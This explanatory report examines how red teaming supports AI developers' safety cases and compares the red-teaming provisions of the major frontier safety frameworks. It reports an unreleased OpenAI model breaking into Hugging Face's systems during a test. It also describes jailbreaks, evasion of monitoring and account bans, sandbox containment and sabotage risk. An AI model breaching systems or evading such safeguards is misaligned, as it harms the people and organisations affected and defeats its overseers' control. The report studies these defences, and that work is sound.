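# Red teaming as evidence in AI developers' safety cases

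## Safety cases, safety frameworks and red teaming

In AI, red teaming is an attempt by people or AI systems to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that developers can study and fix the failures. Safeguards are measures to keep a capable model from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse some requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and account bans. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run red-team exercises before they release a new model and report on the results. Increasingly, they also cite those results as evidence that the release is safe.

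Developers set out that reasoning in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from all its most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where assurance had long meant following rules about how to design a product. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case makes the company responsible for that assessment and starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows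 otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The arguments explain why the evidence is sufficient reason to think the objectives have been met. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, and the scope specifies the conditions under which the safety case holds.

A Scottish nuclear reactor shows the parts at work. The core of Reactor 3 at Hunterston B contained about 3,000 graphite bricks, which shrink and crack with age. In March 2018 an inspection found more cracked bricks than the existing safety case allowed for, and the reactor stayed shut while its operator, EDF, wrote a new one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) sets out what EDF argued:

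- Objectives: control rods and fuel must move freely, gas must cool the core, and the graphite must go on slowing neutrons, even after an earthquake of a severity expected once in 10,000 years.
- Arguments: a cautious forecast of the cracking over the next period of operation lies well below 1,331 cracked bricks, a level of damage at which the core would still do its work.
- Evidence: inspections of the core, and computer models of how cracked bricks and the surrounding building behave in normal running and in an earthquake.
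- Scope: about six months of operation, then a fresh inspection and a new safety case.

The previous case had put the tolerable number at 700 bricks, and EDF justified the higher figure by improvements in its modelling. The reactor itself had not become any sounder, so a reader of a safety case has to check that kind of justification. The regulator's inspectors assessed the case for more than two years before they let the reactor restart, according to the regulator's announcement, *ONR gives permission for return to service at Hunterston B* (2020).

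Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence includes evaluation results, expert consultation and a report by external red-teamers. The case allows for a year's expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, after which the developer must write a new case.

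Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case concerns outcomes. "The developer tested the system with the best available techniques" and "experts attacked the model for 1,000 hours" both describe a process. Either could be true of an unsafe system, so someone still has to explain what the testing shows about the risk.

A developer can comply with its safety framework by showing that its model falls below every capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A safety case must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), by the evaluation group METR, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, arguably already contain implicit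 arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Researchers have sketched more explicit ones, though *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that none of the alignment safety-case work it lists had gone through formal peer review.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments by the reason they give for expecting no catastrophe:

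- Inability: the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it.
- Control: the system could not cause the outcome given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the outcome but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the system poses no catastrophic risk.

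Red teaming can provide direct evidence for the first three kinds of argument. For an inability argument, the red team works out how someone might cause harm with an unrestricted copy of the model, then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of carrying out the plan could also do. The model must still fail those tasks after further training aimed at them. For a control argument, the red team looks for the best strategies a malicious user or a misbehaving model could use and tries them against the restrictions. Trustworthiness arguments include the claim that a model withstands jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse), and red teams can search for these. Deference arguments depend on first showing that the AI advisers are trustworthy, so red teaming bears on them only indirectly.

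In practice the categories overlap. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests belongs under trustworthiness, while a classifier that blocks the answer belongs under control. A developer may rely on both to show that its product will not help a terrorist, and a red team that attacks the finished product tests both together.

An inability argument is the easiest of the four to support with existing methods, but it becomes weaker as models improve. METR quotes OpenAI's judgement that versions of its deep research model without safeguards were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue from its safeguards or its behaviour, and the red team has to test whether anyone can make the model use that ability rather than whether the model has it.

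Clymer and colleagues say that when an inability argument relies on a red team, the team must be "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding ways to cause harm. The same condition applies to their control argument. They concede that it is hard to show that a team meets this condition, because no red team is likely to think of everything. For example, users may increase a model's abilities by connecting it to other software in ways the testers never tried.

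### How red teaming differs from other tests

One risk is that a chat model could help a person without specialist training make a biological weapon. Several kinds of test provide evidence about that risk.

A capability test measures what a model can do, and a benchmark is a capability test with a fixed set of questions and a score. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses automated benchmarks of hundreds of questions to assess a model's abilities quickly. It also runs human uplift studies, which look for what people can do with a model that they could not do without it. In the example, a benchmark would show how many questions about laboratory work the model answers correctly. An uplift study would compare novices who have the model with novices who do not.

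In red teaming, a person or another AI system converses with the model and can change approach after each answer. The institute's red-teamers are experts in the threat who work through scenarios in depth. Their freedom to adapt lets them find things that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but it also makes two exercises hard to compare, since much depends on who did the testing.

Anthropic's early work on this same harm shows how the tests can be used together. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. The experts first helped define the threat model, meaning who could cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. Anthropic then taught them to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the monitoring that protected its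 public products. It used their findings to build quantitative tests that it could repeat on later models. A single alarming answer was weak evidence, because a model adds to the danger only if it gives precise and reliable information across many tasks.

That exercise measured what the model could do without most of its safeguards. A red team can instead attack the product as the public receives it, to test whether the safeguards work. Both are called red teaming, but they support different claims. If experts get nothing useful from an unprotected model, that is evidence that the model lacks the ability to help them. The same result from a protected model could also mean that the safeguards worked, and the exercise alone cannot show which explanation is right.

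In a penetration test, recruited experts try to find weaknesses in a particular computer system. For the chat model, that could mean trying to break into the company's servers and steal the model, after which no safeguard on the public product would matter. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) contrasts penetration testing with security red teaming, which models an adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary might use.

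An audit checks conduct or records against a standard. For example, an auditor might check whether a company ran the biological tests it promised in its safety framework and reported them accurately. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who mistake it for one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. Using red teaming in a safety case conflicts with this advice, because the findings go to a reviewer who must pass or fail the system.

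### From war games to safety frameworks

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s to look for weaknesses in classified systems before an enemy did. Majumdar and colleagues stress that earlier red teams also questioned plans and assumptions, and they criticize AI companies for narrowing the practice to looking for flaws in finished models.

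*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI but did not specify what skills an attacker would need. The practice became widely known with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives their number as more than 50, while the Frontier Model Forum gives it as 41. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. They tested early versions with few safeguards and later versions with safeguards still in development, and OpenAI used their findings to change the model before launch.

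The system card described the red teaming as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It acknowledged that many testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that the choice of testers had probably influenced what they looked for. A footnote added that OpenAI was working towards clearer terms than "red team", partly "to avoid false assurances".

Governments have adopted the term "red teaming". A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as structured testing "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and required some developers to share their results. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the order has since been rescinded and that red teaming also serves to calm the public, governments and investors.

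Safety frameworks spread over the same period. The first appeared in September 2023, and by the following May only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one that METR considered detailed. That month, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the text, which *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces, they promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to carry out "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. Four more companies signed later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than double the number a year before. Some of this is no longer voluntary, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The frameworks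 have grown fuller, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that they still have "weak teeth".

### Finding faults and showing that they are rare

Red teaming began as a way to find faults, which takes only one success. If a tester gets a chat model to give real help with a biological weapon, the fault exists, however the tester found it, and the developer can start fixing it. The central difficulty in using red teaming as evidence in a safety case is that it must then support the claim that such faults are rare or too hard for an attacker to exploit.

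A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. It shows that these testers, with their skills and tools, did not get past the safeguards in the time they had. To extend that result to public use, the developer must argue that real attackers will do no better. Those attackers will look for the weakest point in the safety case, and once one of them finds it, others can copy the method. This makes the problem harder than the one EDF faced at Hunterston, where the risk came from graphite rather than from deliberate attacks.

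Clymer and colleagues point out that a test may mislead if evaluators put less work into finding jailbreaks than users collectively do after release. Based on the published figures, outside experts spent between 400 and 2,000 hours in total testing GPT-4. If a product has ten million users and one in a thousand spends an hour trying to break it, those users spend 10,000 hours in total.

A developer can make a safety case without claiming that no fault exists, which nobody could establish by testing. The developer can concede that a skilled attacker will sometimes get an answer, and argue that a novice would need a great many answers and could not get them before monitoring led to a ban. This argument depends on evasion cost, the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards and have a given number of harmful requests fulfilled. Successful attacks are useful evidence for such an argument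 if someone recorded how long they took and what the attacker knew at the start.

The early exercises seldom produced a public record of that kind. Feffer and colleagues examined six of them, including GPT-4's, and found no standard for reporting. Developers usually disclosed their spending on crowdworkers but not on expert teams, whose effort matters most to a claim about skilled attackers.

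## What developers' frameworks ask red teaming to show

A safety framework sets out when a developer must run a red-team exercise, which document records the outcome, and who decides whether the outcome is good enough. Some exercises test the model without safeguards, and others test the safeguards. Under most frameworks, the developer itself decides whether to run a particular exercise and what counts as a pass.

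### OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by meaningfully helping novices make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent.

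OpenAI uses a Capabilities Report to record what a model can do. Before release, it runs automated tests on every model that might plausibly cross a threshold, and it decides in advance which scores would indicate a crossing. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Bringing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find better elicitation methods.

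The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". Expert red teaming is an option only in the deep dive, alongside consultations with specialists and laboratory studies. If the automated scores stay below their limits, the group may decide that a model lacks High capability before any human has red-teamed it. An argument that a model is unable to cause severe harm can therefore be based on automated tests alone.

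Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must complete a second document, the Safeguards Report, before releasing it. The report covers the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work. It also gives an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. To show that malicious users will not cause severe harm, OpenAI can make three claims:

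- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses to give it and withstands jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: the model may sometimes help, but automated and human monitors stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who have access will not use the model to cause severe harm.

At least one of these claims has to cover each "plausible known" route to severe harm. If a red team finds a new plausible route, OpenAI therefore has to cover it too, even if nobody has used it in an attack.

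An appendix gives examples of evidence that could support each claim. For robustness, OpenAI suggests automated and expert red teaming that measures "success per resources", meaning how much attackers achieve with the time, money and skill they use. It also suggests counting the jailbreaks found in earlier products and using results from benchmarks and public bounties. For monitoring, red-teamers would try to evade each stage of review while OpenAI measured how many attacks the review caught and how many of its alarms were false. They would also try to open many accounts without detection, because a ban achieves little if the banned user can return. To test whether the monitors detect a model that misbehaves on its own, red-teamers might play the part of such a model or train one to be hostile.

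Measuring red teamers' success relative to the resources they use would help show how hard a safeguard is to evade, but the appendix gives no numerical threshold for passing. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it will identify an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, which leaves it to choose the number case by case. It also describes the appendix as illustrative and acknowledges that many of the techniques need further research.

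The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped an earlier way of testing safeguards. Under the first draft, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would train a model to bring out its dangerous abilities, then run the same tests on it with and without mitigations. OpenAI now calls it "flawed" to re-run capability tests on the safeguarded model. Suppose an unprotected model answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions and the protected version refuses all 100. The safeguards evidently block those questions as worded, but an attacker would reword them, split them up or disguise their purpose, and a fixed test doesn't include such attempts. The second version instead calls for assessing each safeguard separately, and the red team acts as the attacker.

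OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and so to do little new stress-testing for most releases. A Safeguards Report may therefore rely on attacks against an earlier model. A more capable successor may reveal more harmful information if the same safeguards fail, and people may find new ways to jailbreak it. The framework does call for a new assessment after a significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers train it further, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

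### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's firmest promise in the framework is not to release a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or their designee then makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may act without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

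OpenAI's framework makes testing by outsiders discretionary. The company will work with third parties to stress-test safeguards if it judges that a release warrants this and if high-quality testing is available. It says it "may" seek such testing in particular for models above the High threshold. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI could therefore release a model in full compliance with the framework without anyone outside the company having attacked its safeguards.

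OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. A competitor's release could therefore make a previously unacceptable red-team result acceptable.

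In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The new framework also covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Expert red teaming again serves as additional evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. These are the argument and scope of a safety case, although OpenAI does not use that term here.

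OpenAI also reports in this text that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under this policy, if experts in a red-team exercise find nothing alarming but had too little time or too few tools to be sure, their result gives OpenAI no reason to leave the safeguards off.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases for training

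The Preparedness Framework mostly concerns the release of finished models, but in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Many of the framework's safeguards apply only once OpenAI judges a model dangerous enough, so an underestimate can leave a dangerous model without them.

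OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave a further reason for concern. Early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company announced the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It also paused about two weeks of training and made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring required roughly 20 per cent extra computing.

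Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and *Path to Astra* set out stronger safeguards for the model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version remains the latest full text.

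OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives guidance on training, which the 2025 text treats only briefly. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

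*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines in detail. Under the guidelines, red teaming supports the claim that a model in training cannot get out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which it runs. Testers continuously attack the sandbox and the systems around it, and OpenAI fixes the weaknesses they find. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready to immediately pause every affected training run if a newly discovered weakness might invalidate the safety case.

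The guidelines also change who can object. A colleague of the people who wrote the safety case looks for flaws in its argument and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the chief executive can approve a release against the advisory group's recommendation. The veto is a real constraint, though everyone who holds it works for OpenAI. The guidelines are also less settled than the framework, since OpenAI was still putting them into practice in September and expected to revise them within weeks.

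By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its practice. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. Advanced training takes place without live access to the internet, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. Red teaming during research is therefore evidence about whether the model can escape containment, while after release it is mainly evidence about whether a malicious user can get dangerous help.

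### Anthropic's red-teaming standard of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's framework used to contain a more definite test. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level.

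The third level, ASL-3, required Anthropic to show by red teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to be able to extract dangerous information consistently from its public products. Information counted as dangerous if it would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with what other tools offered. An isolated jailbreak would not violate this standard, nor would an answer that any search engine could provide. If the red team failed to extract such information, Anthropic still had to argue that its testers were at least as capable as the attackers it had in mind.

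This wording dates from October 2024. According to Anthropic's (2026) public list of changes to the policy, the two revisions in 2025 concerned capability thresholds and the types of insider that the company's security measures had to stop. The red-teaming standard stayed the same. Anthropic recorded its findings in a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its own two reports parallel them. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision.

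These commitments were specific enough for Anthropic to tell when it had broken them, but nobody outside the company enforced them, and the company could rewrite them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

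### The argument for activating ASL-3

Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It activated the protections as a precaution, because it had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but could no longer rule this out. It also published a report explaining why it considered the protections sufficient.

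The argument starts from a threat model in which someone who wants to build such a weapon needs help with many steps over a long period, so a single forbidden answer would help them little. The greatest danger is therefore a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that makes a safeguarded model answer nearly any forbidden request. Anthropic argued that its protections made universal jailbreaks hard to find, that monitoring would detect many of the ones people did find, and that the company could then block them quickly.

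Its 2024 plan had described the layers behind this argument. Access controls would fit the safeguards to different groups of users. Classifiers would work in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring would examine conversations afterwards, and a rapid-response procedure would deal with newly discovered jailbreaks. Red teaming and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, tested the defences and supplied new examples for retraining the classifiers.

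Anthropic kept the claim narrow: it did not aim to block every jailbreak that works on one kind of question, or to keep commonly available facts from users. This makes the claim easier to support with red teaming, because the testers know what counts as success. However, a patient attacker might combine several narrow jailbreaks to get through the steps one at a time. To address this, Anthropic needs evidence that its monitoring would detect the attacker in time, which an exercise that counts only universal jailbreaks does not provide.

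### Risk Reports under version 3

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. Each report covers the threat models, the evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards and how effective they are, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it does publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

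The new policy keeps a demanding standard for red teaming, but as a recommendation. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer present a "strong argument" that misuse will not become significantly more likely. This will probably require a strong case that jailbreakers cannot get around the safeguards reliably and for long. If a model could replace scarce world-class weapons experts, even well-funded and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably.

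These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which includes keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones and continuing red teaming and bounties. It expects to keep meeting the recommended standard for basic weapons but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

By the time its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to have an internal red team that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. This goal is unusually specific, and it would give a reader some way to judge whether the team is good enough. The comparison would leave out attackers who never take part in a bounty, such as those working for a government. Anthropic describes goals of this kind as public targets on which it will report progress, rather than hard commitments.

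Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then share the Risk Report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway. Once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep it in place or report the change. The company may therefore weaken a safeguard that red-teamers have tested, as long as it discloses this and makes a strong attempt to keep any lasting change from significantly increasing the risk.

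### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. The earlier policy required it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. The company acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

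Anthropic also found fixed thresholds increasingly hard to apply. Two weeks before it rewrote its policy, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. In the new policy, Anthropic says that it cannot specify in advance which tests will resolve such questions or which safeguards will be sufficient. Presenting an argument instead lets a developer use the best evidence available at the time.

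The objection is that Anthropic now both writes the argument and judges its strength. The company comes close to conceding this when it warns that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer that third parties decide which developers' arguments are adequate. Until they do, a Risk Report could describe a red-team exercise in great detail and readers would still have no agreed standard for saying that Anthropic had failed.

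*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published on the day the policy was released, anticipates that some readers will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic also judged itself under the old policy, which gave the same two officers the final say.

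That reply understates what has changed, though it is correct about the company's formal powers. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to publicly revise its rules before it could release a model whose safeguards had failed the red-teaming standard. METR found similar rules in an early comparison of three leading frameworks, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient. Under version 3, Anthropic can acknowledge that a safeguard is weak and still go ahead if it judges that the benefits justify the risk. It has kept a firmer promise for one situation. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

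Version 3 of Anthropic's framework improves the record in some respects. A Risk Report covers the company's models together, including some the public never sees, and must connect the red-team results to an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic also plans to have outsiders review some of these reports, and at least 200 employees can read them without redactions. In a separate annual review, a third party will check whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

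### Google DeepMind and other developers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires what it calls a "safety case" before general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level", Google's name for a capability threshold. Developers build the case while they test how robust the safeguards are, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate. Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. After release, Google updates the safety case based on further red teaming and changes to the threat models.

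This gives red teaming a clear place in the argument, but Google sets no level of resistance that a model must show. Google also does not fully specify who approves the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a passage that gives this role to bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, "and/or" other internal councils.

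Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025 that gave red teaming a similar supporting role. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* provided for red teaming on cyber, chemical and biological risks once a model performed well enough in those fields, with outside experts "when appropriate". Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* listed expert red teaming alongside automated benchmarks and uplift studies. At both companies, senior leaders decided whether to release a model.

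Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* provided for a further evaluation after the company added safeguards, to check that the model's dangerous capabilities now rated as low or medium. OpenAI rejected much the same method two months later. OpenAI's criticism would apply to Microsoft's framework if the evaluators only repeated the original tests, but not if they attacked the safeguards. Microsoft left that choice to the evaluators.

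xAI set a numerical limit in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025: its models should answer fewer than one in 20 requests that they are supposed to refuse. A number makes it easy to tell whether the company has met its own standard. It is weak evidence of safety, however, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-20 chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a better than 90 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

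### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What red teaming supports | Where the result goes | Who decides | What the company may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Judgements of capability; claims that safeguards withstand attack | Deep dives; Safeguards Report | Chief executive or delegate, on an internal group's advice | Whether to hold a deep dive, the pass mark, outside testing |
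| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Judgements of capability | Documented justification of acceptable risk | OpenAI, on advice from its internal group | When to use expert red teaming |
| OpenAI, training guidelines, September 2026 | Containment during training | Safety case and dissent report | Senior leaders, each with a veto | The guidelines themselves, which are still changing |
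| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Attackers are highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently | Safeguards Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | How to show that the standard is met |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Safeguards are hard to get around reliably | Risk Report | The same two officers; sometimes also the board and trust | What counts as a strong argument |
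| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safeguards are adequate for the capability reached | Safety case | Internal governance body | The form of testing and the pass mark |
| Meta, February 2025 | Judgements of capability and risk | Internal risk assessment | Senior leaders | When to involve outside experts |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Risk is low or medium after safeguards | Internal capability assessments | Executive officers or delegates | Whether to attack the safeguards or repeat earlier tests |
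| Amazon, February 2025 | Judgements of capability; adequacy of safeguards | Internal evaluation results | Senior leaders | The mix of tests |
| xAI, August 2025 | Refusal of restricted requests | Measured answer rate | The company's management | Which requests to test |

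## How a red-team exercise is designed to count as evidence

Most frameworks let the developer design the red-team exercise, and the design largely determines what the result can show. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes red teaming that finds examples of bad behaviour, which serve as an "existence proof", from red teaming that produces a measurement. A safety case built on safeguards usually needs a measurement.

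### Two exercises for one chatbot

Suppose a company is about to release a fictional chatbot, Juniper. Without safeguards, Juniper could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company wants evidence that its safeguards prevent this. It could run either of these exercises:

| Step | Fault-finding exercise | Measurement exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Anything harmful | A novice with up to $30,000 who wants to make a known biological weapon |
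| Requests | Whatever the testers think of | 40 requests covering each stage of the work |
| Safeguards | A version still in development | The release version, with a separate test of account bans |
| Testers | 15 employees | 20 outside specialists with no stake in the company |
| Time and pay | Two weeks on normal salary | Three months, with a bonus for each request fulfilled |
| Grading | Testers report alarming answers | A score for each answer, relative to the unprotected model's answer |
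| Record | A list of faults | Hours spent and requests fulfilled for every tester, including those who failed |

The fault-finding exercise is worth running, but if it finds no faults, the company will still know little about what a specialist could do in three months. The measurement exercise can produce a result such as "the fastest of 20 specialists needed 90 hours to get ten of the 40 requests answered", which the company can compare with the effort it expects from real attackers.

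Microsoft's early tests of its Bing chatbot were designed to find faults. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 of the company's experts first probed the raw GPT-4 model to find as many risks as possible. More than 50 then attacked the chatbot in weekly rounds, with its safeguards in place, and found further risks. The forum says these rounds did not replace measurement at scale.

### Guidance from the UK institute and OpenAI

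In February 2025 the UK government's testing body published a guide to more rigorous tests of safeguards, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, with a template of questions for developers. A summary, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps:

1. State the requirements. The developer says what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. A rule that users may not use the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.
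2. Plan the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the whole arrangement effective over time.
3. Document the evidence. This can include red teaming of the whole system or its parts, fixed sets of test questions, and automated attacks. Third parties should gather evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
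4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient. The developer writes a justification, which the institute would like it to share with outside reviewers and publish, redacted if necessary.

Red teaming is part of the third step, so before the testers start work, the developer should have written down what the safeguards must achieve. A developer that sees the results first can choose a requirement that its safeguards happen to meet.

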